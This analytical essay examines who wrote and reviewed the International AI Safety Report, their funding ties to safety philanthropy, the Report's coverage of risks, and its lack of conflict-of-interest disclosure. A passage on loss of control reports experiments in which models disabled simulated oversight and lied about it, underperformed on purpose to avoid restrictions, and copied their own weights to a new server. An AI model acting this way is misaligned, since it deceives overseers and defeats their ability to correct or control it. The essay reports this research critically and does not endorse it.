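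An earlier job, fellowship or grant could influence a writer's views through gratitude or habit. Someone who spends their twenties among people worried about catastrophe may come to find the worry natural. But you can't tell from a CV whether they were already worried before the fellowship, or whether they have changed their mind.

These links are also common because the donors were paying for training when few others were. In the round that included Mindermann, the Long-Term Future Fund made 13 grants. One went to a camp for prospective safety researchers, and three paid individuals at least partly to build technical skills. The camp's organisers told the fund that the early-career stage was poorly covered, especially in Europe. In 2025, a chair who wanted writers with several years' experience of AI risk would have come across many former fellows and grantees, regardless of his opinion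 of their donors.

That explanation fits Andriushchenko's doctorate but not his $1 million grant, which is recent enough to give him an interest in keeping a donor's goodwill. It also fits the specialists in loss of control better than the lead writers, whose main task was to combine other people's research into a readable report. Bengio could have found people with that skill in public health or climate science, where few have ever applied to an AI safety donor.

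Whether it is unusual for all five leaders to have such links depends on how common the links are among the people he might have chosen instead, and nobody seems to have measured that. Researchers whose papers the Report cites would be a reasonable comparison group. The five would look like a skewed selection if a third of those researchers had similar links, but fairly ordinary for the field if four-fifths did.

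## Government nominees, senior advisers, reviewers and the secretariat

Most of the people credited in the 2026 edition did not write it. Besides the Chair, his two advisers and the 33 writers, the Report credits 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel and 24 senior advisers, who could comment on drafts but not change them. Employers are clear for 52 of those 56 people, and none of the 52 works for the nine specialist organisations that employ ten of the writers. Employer links to safety philanthropy are therefore more common among the writers than among the panel members and senior advisers. Such links also exist among the outside reviewers and at AISI, whose chief scientist has founded a research organisation with a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

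### The governments' nominees

The UK government gave each of the 30 nations invited to Bletchley Park a seat on the Panel. Each government picks its own nominee, and the nominees' backgrounds differ widely. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and India chose a professor of data science and AI. Italy chose a legal expert, and Türkiye chose the official who handles EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry.

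The table sorts the 2026 members by the jobs they held in July 2025, when the UK government last updated its list. It adds Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, whom the Australian Government names as its nominee. It also corrects an apparent copying error that gave the South Korean member the Nigerian member's job. The UK government had earlier placed the South Korean member at Seoul National University.

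| Type of employer | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, agency or government office | 12 | Canada, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK |
| Public research institute or advisory body | 5 | Australia, China, Germany, Netherlands, Ukraine |
| University | 4 | Brazil, Chile, India, South Korea |
| International body | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
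| Non-profit or similar centre | 3 | Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain |
| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Joined after July 2025, not sorted | 3 | France, Ireland, Philippines |

Some of these categories are debatable, but at least 15 of the 32 members work for a government or an international body. For the interim edition, the UK nominated Angela McLean, who advises the whole government. It later nominated Chris Johnson, who was chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the department that sponsors the Report.

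Less can be learned about members' pasts from their employers, and a civil servant may once have held a fellowship from a safety donor. An old link would matter less here than on the writing team because Panel members have no veto. They do have some say before the writing starts. In his foreword to the interim report, which the UK government published, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope". That report also has a section headed "Differing views". The contents page of the January 2025 edition lists no such section, possibly because members had fewer objections or settled for footnotes.

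The UK government also expects members to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which conflicts slightly with their job of criticising drafts.

### The departure of the United States

The Panel began with 32 members in February 2024. The OECD joined in time for the first full edition, making 33, and the United States left before the second. No other country or body has joined or left.

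The US seat had belonged to the Department of Commerce. Saif Khan held it for the first two editions, and by July 2025 the nominee was Abby Warren, one of the department's lawyers. The UK government still described a panel of 30 countries in the Key Update of November 2025, but the panel in the edition published ten weeks later has 29. Bengio said the US had given feedback on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or wanted less to do with international agreements, several of which the US was leaving at the time.

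The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer officially supports the Report. This matters more for the Report's standing than for its text, because American researchers still work on it. At least eight of the 24 senior advisers come from American institutions.

Governments choose the Panel's members, who have changed less than one might expect of government posts. Of the 32 members in 2026, 25 had also served on the January 2025 Panel, while 13 of the 33 writers had also written for the January 2025 edition. The share of writers whose employers depend on safety philanthropy rose between those editions.

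### The senior advisers

Bengio chooses the senior advisers himself, and not all of them agree with him. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that humans could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of such predictions. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the complaint about a "near-monoculture" in AI safety, has been a senior adviser since the interim report.

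Of the 32 advisers in January 2025, 23 returned for 2026. Vincent Conitzer was the only newcomer, bringing the group to 24. The nine who left include the IMF's Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and ETH Zurich.

Going by the employers listed in January 2025, 16 of the 23 returning advisers work for universities. The other seven work for research institutes, a think tank, a professional association and similar bodies. At least six of the 23 work for an institution where safety philanthropy has funded someone, but in four cases we can infer almost nothing from this. For example, Jaan Tallinn's fund supported Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but that support has no evident bearing on the advice of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist.

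The other two links are closer. Russell founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, presumably the one where Tallinn's fund supported Andrew Critch's work. Bernhard Schölkopf is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where Maksym Andriushchenko runs a group with funding from Coefficient Giving.

Even counting Russell and Schölkopf, this group appears to depend much less on safety donors than the writing team does. Most of its members are senior academics with permanent posts, who would keep their salaries if these donors left the field. But a tenured professor can share a donor's worries without needing the donor's money. Hinton's and Russell's public warnings are better evidence of their views than any grant to their universities.

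The UK government disclosed some advisers' job changes, noting that Pascale Fung contributed before joining Meta and Paul Christiano before joining the US AI Safety Institute. No similar note appears beside the name of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a writer of the 2026 report who also works part-time at Google DeepMind.

Narayanan's name on the list doesn't mean that he agreed with the text. The January 2025 edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular person in the writing or advisory groups. Senior advisers also lack the Panel's right to record a dissent, so a critic whom Bengio overruled would have to object elsewhere. Including critics as advisers makes it more likely that the writers heard the main objections, but it doesn't show how they responded.

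### Counting the "over 100 independent experts"

The official totals for the first two editions are easy to reproduce by counting the people named in expert roles. The UK government credited 75 experts with the interim report, which excludes the Chair, and 96 with the January 2025 edition, which includes the Chair. The same method doesn't reach 100 for the 2026 edition.

| Role | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
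|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing team | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Advisers to the Chair | – | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **76** | **96** | **92** |
| Official figure | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |

The official figure rose even though fewer people held these roles. The suggested citation for the 2026 edition has 93 names because it includes Edward Felten, who advised on the earlier editions but isn't on the 2026 list of advisers.

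The count can pass 100 in at least two ways. Adding the 14 members of the secretariat gives 106, but nine of them work for a UK government institute and hardly count as independent of the UK government. The more natural reading is to add informal reviewers and the subject specialists who read early drafts, which would make "over 100 experts contributed" a fair statement.

"Independent" is harder to defend, since at least 15 of the 92 work for governments or international bodies. A nominee employed by the government that nominated them isn't independent of it. The word fits better if it applies only to the writers, which is how the UK government used it in the first two editions when it referred to "the independent experts writing this report".

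The press release for the 2026 edition, which AAP carried, goes further and describes the Report as "authored by" over 100 independent experts, which overstates the number of writers by a factor of three. The same sentence lists the Panel separately as a backer of the Report, and without the Panel only 60 of the 92 people remain. Bengio made a similar overstatement at the start, in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* from February 2024. He promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but they only got a chance to comment.

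Using the "over 100" figure also makes the writers' links look rarer than they are. The 12 writers with known links are 36% of the 33-person writing team, which is the right denominator for judging control of the text. Dividing 12 by "over 100" gives less than 12% and assumes that none of the other contributors has a link.

### Reviewers with colleagues on the writing team

Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition also employed one of its writers.

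| Reviewer | Colleague on the 2026 writing team | Majority funding from safety philanthropy? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Sam Manning | Yes |
| CLTR | Richard Moulange | Probably |
| SaferAI | Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead | Probably |
| Carnegie Endowment | Scott Singer | Not classed as such |
| Alan Turing Institute | Vasilios Mavroudis | Not classed as such |

Reviewers who work with a writer can be useful, because they may know the subject well and colleagues can be blunt with each other. But their organisation has some interest in its employee's work doing well, and the reviewer and writer are more likely to have read the same papers and missed the same objections. An editor at a scientific journal would normally look for a reviewer from another organisation.

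The Carnegie Endowment had three roles in the same edition, because the senior adviser Jane Munga also works there. It then published the finished Report on its website under Singer's and Munga's names. Google DeepMind joins these five organisations if part-time jobs count, because it reviewed the 2026 edition and employs Kasirzadeh part-time.

SaferAI, CLTR and Carnegie all reviewed the January 2025 edition but had nobody on its writing team, and a year later each had someone on the team. Bengio may have recruited from organisations whose reviewers had been helpful. That would be a sensible way to find writers, but it would also tend to draw the team from organisations already close to the Report. The pattern could equally be a coincidence in a small field.

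The January 2025 edition lists 19 reviewers from civil society. Only three of them, GovAI, CLTR and SaferAI, are classed here as getting most of their money from safety donors, based on confirmed or probable evidence. The others include the Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation, the Israel Democracy Institute and an association for AI policy in Türkiye. A few of these 16 may depend on the same donors, but as a group they have a much wider range of interests than the specialist bodies on the writing team.

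Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the next one, with OpenAI among the additions. A company might want the writers to play down a risk in its own product and stress one in a rival's. The published lists don't show what any company asked for.

Besides Campos, the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition included Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Gleave is therefore strongly linked to these funders through his employer, but informal reviewers have about as little power over the text as anyone the Report lists.

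### The secretariat and its host

The secretariat has grown with each edition, mostly at Mila. The interim report named only one member, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, alongside an unnamed UK government team at AISI. The January 2025 edition listed eight people at AISI and two at Mila, and the 2026 edition lists nine and five. More than a third of the named staff now work at Mila, which Bengio founded, up from a fifth. This shifts a little control of the process from the UK government to Bengio as Chair.

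The Report lists these people's names but not their job titles or careers. More is known about AISI's leaders, whose earlier links are mainly to industry. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer until recently, was previously governance lead at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Henry de Zoete, appointed director in August 2026, is a technology founder and government adviser who helped set up AISI (UKTN, 2026, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*).

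Irving now has the largest documented link to safety philanthropy of anyone connected with the Report. In June 2026 he and colleagues launched Resolution, first called Sequent, a non-profit that works on making AI systems behave as intended. Its founders include two other members of AISI's Alignment Team. According to Resolution, they initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Within weeks they had $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which calls it its largest AI safety grant ever.

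Resolution will get $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first, though the founders want to raise money elsewhere later. The $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so Irving's organisation will be a funder as well as a grantee.

This money cannot have affected the 2026 edition, which came out in February. Resolution announced the grant in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires (2026), and the process had taken six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The founders still described Irving as AISI's chief scientist when they launched in June, so he may well have been negotiating with Coefficient Giving while he was a senior UK official. People often arrange their next job before leaving the last one, and there is no sign that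 the talks had anything to do with the Report.

Irving has slight ties to the Report itself. The secretariat thanked him, among others, for comments and support on the January 2025 edition. The website of LawZero, Bengio's laboratory, has a page titled *Geoffrey Irving* that lists his AISI post but not what he does for LawZero. Resolution's founders came from AISI's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded LawZero a grant. Bengio, the Report's Chair, and Irving, chief scientist of the institute that administers it, therefore knew each other's work through several channels. Such links are common among senior researchers in a small field, and these gave Irving no authority over the text.

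The link may continue after Geoffrey Irving leaves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its undated staff page, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists him as chief scientist, but in *Reflections on AISI* he writes that he is leaving for family reasons and will "continue on in an advisory capacity". If AISI runs the secretariat for a third edition, it will take advice from someone whose organisation relies on Coefficient Giving. His advice would probably concern technical research, which has little to do with collating Panel members' comments. AISI could clarify this by stating what he advises on.

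Irving's description of the institute is arguably more relevant to the Report than his grant. He writes that he had never before worked at an organisation "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". He means this as praise, and he adds that experts disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible. But AISI's staff also sort the comments on the Report, which is about how seriously to take AI. If the secretariat shares the outlook he describes, it could read sceptical comments less sympathetically, regardless of who funds its staff.

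## Whether the staffing shows in what the report says

The published text only weakly supports the idea that safety philanthropy has shaped the Report. If it had, one would expect the Report to concentrate on severe risks and present loss of control one-sidedly, and sceptics to have left. Severe risks do take up a larger share of the 2026 edition than of the 2025 edition, but only because Bengio's team cut other subjects, for which there are several plausible reasons. Both editions treat loss of control cautiously, and well-known sceptics still work on the Report.

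### The narrower scope in 2026

The January 2025 edition has 13 sections on specific risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Bengio and colleagues say they left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition also no longer has sections on the gap between countries in AI research or the market power of a few AI companies. The only new section, on human autonomy, covers people's reliance on AI tools and companion apps.

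Bengio justified the narrower scope by citing the uncertainty at the frontier and the UN panel's broader remit. But the label for the remaining topics, "emerging risks", doesn't explain the selection very well. The most advanced models can be biased too, and the 2026 edition still covers scams and fake intimate images, which are already well documented. The governments' declaration at Bletchley Park explains most of the choices, though not why the report kept the labour market. It linked the frontier of AI to misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and treated human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns.

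In August 2024, before the 2026 edition, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between a broad UN report, with governments heavily involved, and a narrow annual report written by independent scientists. They thought one report on everything would give governments more to disagree about, while a narrow report alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers.

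Ng and Singer wrote for the 2026 edition of the Report, and Claire Dennis shares a name with a member of the January 2025 secretariat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which later received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, co-hosted the workshop behind the paper. So the proposal came partly from the people and groups whose influence is in question. But the argument is still sensible, and it matches what governments first asked for in 2023.

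In practice, the division of labour has been untidy, because the UN panel has also emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as Tucker and colleagues complain. The subjects that Bengio's team dropped may therefore not get equal coverage in the other official review. Bengio could hardly have foreseen that in early 2025.

The less flattering explanation is that Bengio, who as Chair could set the scope, cut these subjects because he and the people around him cared less about them. The new writers from donor-funded organisations probably weren't the cause, because he seems to have settled the scope during planning, before the main drafting. His earlier decisions also count against this explanation. In the interim report he promised to cover the environment and the "AI Divide" between countries more fully, and the 2025 edition did so. Mindermann, who had earlier received a grant from an effective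 altruist fund, was the scientific lead of that broad edition. If such links made people neglect everyday harms, the 2025 edition should have neglected them too.

A critic of the AI industry could just as plausibly attribute the cut to AI companies. Copyright, privacy, energy use and market power are all awkward subjects for them, and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 edition. Because the cut suits both safety donors and AI companies, it is poor evidence of either group's influence.

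### How many pages each risk gets

The table shows how the balance changed, based on the page numbers in the contents pages. Each section's page count runs from its first page to the page before the next section begins.

| Risk | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Manipulation of opinion | 5 | 7 |
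| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Environment | 11 | – |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Privacy | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 5 | – |
| Market concentration | 5 | – |
| Global research divide | 4 | – |
| **Total** | **87** | **51** |

Loss of control takes up 11% of these pages in 2025 and 16% in 2026. Loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, all of which could be catastrophic, together take up 30% in 2025 and 43% in 2026.

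The increase in the severe risks' share of pages comes entirely from cuts to other subjects. Among the seven subjects that appear in both editions, loss of control fell from 20% of the pages to 18%, and the three severe risks together fell from 53% to 50%. The 2026 report has slightly fewer pages on the severe risks than the previous edition and far fewer on everything else. Even so, 29 of the 51 pages in 2026 cover other subjects, such as fraud, unreliable products and jobs.

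About three of the interim report's 22 pages, or 14%, covered loss of control. One page more or less would change that share by nearly five percentage points, so the share can't establish a trend across the three editions.

The share of pages a topic gets shows how much attention it received, but not whether the coverage is slanted. A section can be long because the writers explain why experts disagree, and one alarming page can mislead readers more than ten careful ones. There is also no agreement on how much space loss of control should get. Someone who considers it implausible might want a paragraph, while someone who expects it to end in human extinction might want half the report. The count also leaves out the 2026 edition's 50 pages on risk management, which discuss some of the same dangers, and ignores differences in page layout between the editions.

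### How the writers treat loss of control

The 2025 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition narrows this to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Neither section on loss of control gives a probability. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes three groups of experts: those who find loss of control implausible, those who find it likely, and those who give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it could be so severe. The corresponding summary in the 2026 report describes only experts who find it implausible and experts who find it likely enough to merit attention. Those who simply expect it to happen are no longer a separate group. The change in wording is small, but it makes the section milder, and it came as the share of writers from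 donor-funded organisations was rising.

The International AI Safety Report concluded in both 2025 and 2026 that the AI systems it reviewed could not cause loss of control. The 2025 edition reported that experts agreed on this. The 2026 edition described "early signs of relevant capabilities", but not at the level required for loss of control.

The 2025 section is particularly careful about misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. It presents mixed evidence on whether misalignment will get harder to prevent. People find it harder to judge the results as AI takes on more complex tasks, and more capable systems are better at exploiting mistakes in human feedback. But training with human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, and AI tools can help people give better feedback.

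The International AI Safety Report is also careful with a well-known theoretical argument for worrying about loss of control. According to some mathematical models, most goals would give a sufficiently capable system a reason to evade oversight, because an overseer might interfere with those goals. The report says that some key models "wrongly assume" that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. It adds that researchers don't understand well what a "goal" is in a general-purpose model and can't observe one directly. Writers who wanted to alarm ministers could easily have left these objections out.

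According to the same section, loss of control needn't be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet, and researchers have described the routes from loss of control to disaster only "in broad strokes".

By 2026 there was more experimental evidence to report. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false answers about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one experiment, researchers told a model that certain code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) were its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

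Bengio and colleagues note that the models showed only rudimentary forms of the behaviour, in specific laboratory settings, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also say nobody knew exactly how a loss of control might unfold, what level of ability should trigger mandatory precautions, or whether behaviour seen in the laboratory would carry over to more capable systems. Their evidence stops at the end of November 2025, so their description of what AI agents can't do is already a year old.

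Some features of the 2026 section lean towards concern. It no longer includes the objections to the mathematical models, though the models are gone too, and it drops the comparison with computer viruses. The writers cite six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible. They cite four for the opposing view and give its reasons in one sentence. In both editions, the writers warn that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". A sceptic could reply that this is true of almost any imaginable danger. But the 2025 writers also tell policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises, and the 2026 writers point out that restricting AI could mean losing some of its benefits.

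Bengio's own opinion is much stronger than anything in these sections. In September 2026 he told a meeting at the UN that if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, "it is almost certain" that some systems will get through human defences, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He said that serious risk requires a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system act. The 2026 section has nearly the same three conditions, so he and the writers analyse the problem in the same way, but they don't express the same confidence in print. The UN panel that he co-chairs has also been more restrained than he has, and that same month it warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

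The Chair's other work is easiest to see in a short passage on solutions. The 2026 report describes research into systems that make predictions without acting as agents, and suggests using them as an extra layer of oversight for less trustworthy AI agents. This closely matches Scientist AI, the system that Bengio's laboratory LawZero is building. The passage doesn't mention LawZero, although the contributor list includes it among his affiliations. The approach is one of several in the section, and leaving it out would have been odd. The report doesn't assess how well it would work, but it offers little assessment of most of the others either. Still, ministers would have learned from a short note there that the Chair was raising money for this line of research.

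The 2025 section has a similar omission. It cites the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which several hundred researchers and developers signed, to show how seriously some experts take loss of control, but it doesn't mention that Bengio was one of the signatories.

The UK government's interim report puts an asterisk beside every source that an AI company published, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies. Both full editions also use asterisks. None of the three marks research by organisations that depend on safety philanthropy, including some that employ the Report's own writers. Readers can therefore easily check how much a section relies on companies, but they would have to look up each source to check how much it relies on the donors' grantees.

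The cautious wording doesn't prove that the writers had no strong views. The UK government's rules for the first report required them to present disagreements objectively and acknowledge the limits of their evidence, and dozens of reviewers could complain if they didn't. A team that leaned heavily towards concern might have written similar sentences under those conditions. Still, the Report's wording matters more to a minister reading it than the writers' private opinions do.

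### What sceptical contributors say

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, is the only Panel member whose dissent appears under "Differing views" in the interim report. He objected to the report's negative tone, called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission", and asked for more on how AI affects education and democratic processes.

Seoighe was more satisfied by January 2025. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. He also no longer seemed troubled by the focus on risk, and said the job was to ask "what can go wrong?" By then Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin he named as one of Ireland's experts, had become a senior adviser.

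This is good evidence that a Panel member could change the text through argument, without any veto. Seoighe's mention of the UK team suggests that the secretariat helped make the changes, as the rules allow, though he may only have meant the Report's organisers in general. The 2026 edition undid part of Ireland's success by leaving human rights, among other broader concerns, to other assessments. Ireland had a new nominee by then. The 2026 contents page lists no section for differing views, though a disagreement could still be in a footnote.

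Sayash Kapoor is a more direct test, because he has publicly criticised the way people argue about catastrophic risk. He is a Princeton computer scientist who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI hype, with Arvind Narayanan. He joined the writing team after the interim report and led the 2025 edition's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) reports that Kapoor saw a "drastic shift" in recent years from evidence-based safety to arguments about speculation and existential risk. He still considered the Report an important evidence-based overview and valued it for bringing together people with "wildly different opinions".

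Kapoor also got his own argument into the Report. He thinks the danger of an open model depends on its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can do without it. He cites a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a malicious person could use a language model to help create a bioweapon. All the information was also on Wikipedia, so in his view the exercise revealed little about the extra danger from AI. This argument goes against the more alarming claims about open models, and Bengio let Kapoor, one of its main advocates, lead the section where it mattered most.

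Neither man is a neutral witness, because both have their names on the Report and Ali was writing for Kapoor's university. Articles of this kind would also have been less likely to feature a contributor who felt ignored. Kapoor's return to write for the 2026 edition is stronger evidence than his praise. Narayanan stayed on as a senior adviser.

So did Alondra Nelson, who had called AI safety a near-monoculture. She has since joined digital ministers on a panel about AI safety, with her role on the Report listed beside her name, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*. The panel discussed systemic risks as well as autonomous agents. People of her standing have little need for another advisory post and could leave if they thought the Report misrepresented the science.

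Of the 30 writers from January 2025, 17 did not write for the 2026 edition. Two of them, Privitera and Mindermann, became advisers to Bengio, and three more are listed as informal reviewers. None of the other 12 appears to have resigned in protest. Some may have left because the Report no longer covered their subjects, and others may have been busy. But a disillusioned writer could also have left quietly, so the absence of public resignations is only modest evidence that the sceptics were content.

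### Criticism of the published editions

Pouget and colleagues called the interim report "sober yet prudent" and thought it acknowledged the main uncertainties. Their criticisms were mostly about what it left out. The report covered only general-purpose AI, so it omitted facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already have large effects on society. It also covered only risks, when many countries care at least as much about benefits. Both complaints are fair, but these limits came largely from the governments' original request for a report on the risks of frontier AI.

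American officials haven't said why the United States refused to sign the 2026 edition, so the refusal doesn't show that they found it alarmist.

Complaints that the Report is too mild are harder to find, though its Chair goes further than the text when he speaks for himself. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The writers leave policymakers to decide whether to act. Someone who shares Bengio's fears could reasonably find the Report too mild, which would be surprising if it had been written to spread those fears.

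## Disclosure rules compared with other scientific panels

The Report names its contributors' employers, but no edition appears to include any declarations of interests, and the series appears to have no public conflict-of-interest policy. By contrast, the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the UN's scientific panel on AI all ask their experts to declare interests, though they differ in how much they make public.

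Bengio or the secretariat may have asked the writers privately about their grants and shareholdings, even though there is no published policy. If so, readers can't tell what the writers were asked, who read the answers, or whether anyone recused themselves from a passage as a result.

### What the contributor lists leave out

An employer's name is only a rough guide to a person's interests. The Key Update of November 2025 (Clare et al.) listed Sören Mindermann as "Independent". Ten weeks later, the 2026 edition listed him at Mila. He may have changed jobs, or the editors may have relabelled the same arrangement. Neither list shows when he was employed or who paid him, so a reader can't tell which.

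The lists also leave out second jobs and personal funding. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's part-time post at Google DeepMind, Ben Bucknall's advisory post at AISI and Maksym Andriushchenko's $1 million from Coefficient Giving are public only because somebody else mentioned them. Online biographies rarely list shareholdings, so a writer could own stock in an AI company without readers finding out.

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside research by AI companies so that readers know where the evidence comes from, but it doesn't extend this practice to its own writers.

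### The unpublished conflicts assessment

The UK government assessed conflicts of interest for at least the second Mila contract. In the notice of 23 April 2025, DSIT answered "Yes" beside "Conflicts assessment prepared/revised" but published nothing else about the assessment.

The Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to assess conflicts of interest before they award a contract like this. According to Kahl, they must consider actual conflicts and some circumstances that could make people wrongly think one exists. A peer asked the government in the House of Lords to release the assessment or a summary of it. The minister replied that officials had already confirmed carrying out the assessment and that the law didn't require them to do more. The minister didn't say whether the government would release a summary.

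Kahl doesn't accuse the government of breaking the law, and points out that keeping an assessment confidential doesn't mean it wasn't done. But the rule requiring a department to publish one word doesn't prevent it from publishing more. The minister explained why the government didn't have to release a summary, but gave no reason for withholding it.

Readers would probably learn less about the writers from the assessment than they might hope. DSIT had prepared it by 23 April, and the contract was partly for Mila to find and hire the writers, so officials can't have known who all of them would be. Bengio launched LawZero, his donor-funded laboratory, on 3 June 2025, which was also the contract's estimated start date in DSIT's award notice. LawZero became his largest outside interest, but the assessment left it out unless officials asked him about his plans or revised the assessment later.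 It most likely deals with the overlap that was already obvious in April, that Bengio was both the Chair and the founder of the supplier.

The government has been more open about others in comparable positions. Ian Hogarth, the investor who became AISI's chair, has a public declaration listing his investment firm and several company directorships. It also records that he and the department's top civil servant agreed on measures to manage his potential conflicts of interest.

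A more recent case concerns Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that employs one of the Report's writers. Clifford was about to take a job at Anthropic. In a letter of 18 September 2026 to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the science minister, McDonald (2026), set out what officials had done about it:

- They learned of the job on 31 July and assessed whether Clifford could stay on as chair.
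- In August they agreed that he would keep out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and they added safeguards on what he could do with ARIA's information.
- After he resigned on 6 September, they let him stay until 6 November under further restrictions, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these measures.

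Clifford was joining a company whose business ARIA could affect, and the committee's chair had pressed the government for answers. Bengio's overlapping roles, by contrast, were with non-profits, and his job was to produce a report, not to run a funding body. But McDonald's letter is roughly the kind of summary requested in the Lords, and a similar page about Mila seems unlikely to do any harm.

### How four other bodies handle interests

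Panels have a practical reason to ask for declarations even when they trust their members. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels convened by a global network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". The policy names bias separately from conflict of interest. Members could honestly declare every grant and shareholding and still make up a lopsided panel if they all started from the same opinion.

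Each IPCC expert discloses interests individually, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures in confidence, according to Tucker and colleagues. The public can't see the declarations and has to trust the committee, but someone other than the expert does review them. The rules also come from outside the group of scientists they apply to. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains that the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each leave such policies to a plenary, a meeting of all their member states.

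At the WHO, members' interests are disclosed for particular pieces of work, ahead of meetings and reports. This timing helps because an objection to an expert's role is much more useful before the expert has helped write something. The EMA, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, is the most open of the four. Its searchable database of individual members' disclosure forms lets a patient or a rival company look up an expert without asking permission.

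More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI in autumn 2025. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from discussions or decisions. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Members must disclose "all financial, professional, or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest", according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN doesn't say there that it will publish these disclosures, but it does publish the posts members hold, much as the Report does with employers.

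| Body | What happens to experts' interests | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews individual forms | The forms are confidential |
| WHO | Members disclose them ahead of meetings and reports | More than at the IPCC, less than at the EMA |
| EMA | Members fill in individual forms | A searchable database of the forms |
| UN panel on AI | The UN assesses them before nomination and agrees on recusal where needed | Members' posts, but apparently not their declarations |
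| The Report | No published procedure | Employers |

Bengio appears in this table twice, as co-chair of the UN panel and as Chair of the Report. The UN should therefore have a declaration from him covering LawZero and its donors. The UK government hasn't said whether it has one, although he had more authority over the Report's text than over the UN panel's.

A panel can also exclude people with conflicts of interest instead of asking them to declare those conflicts. While governments were still negotiating the UN panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The proposed working groups could each include up to three specialists with industry ties.

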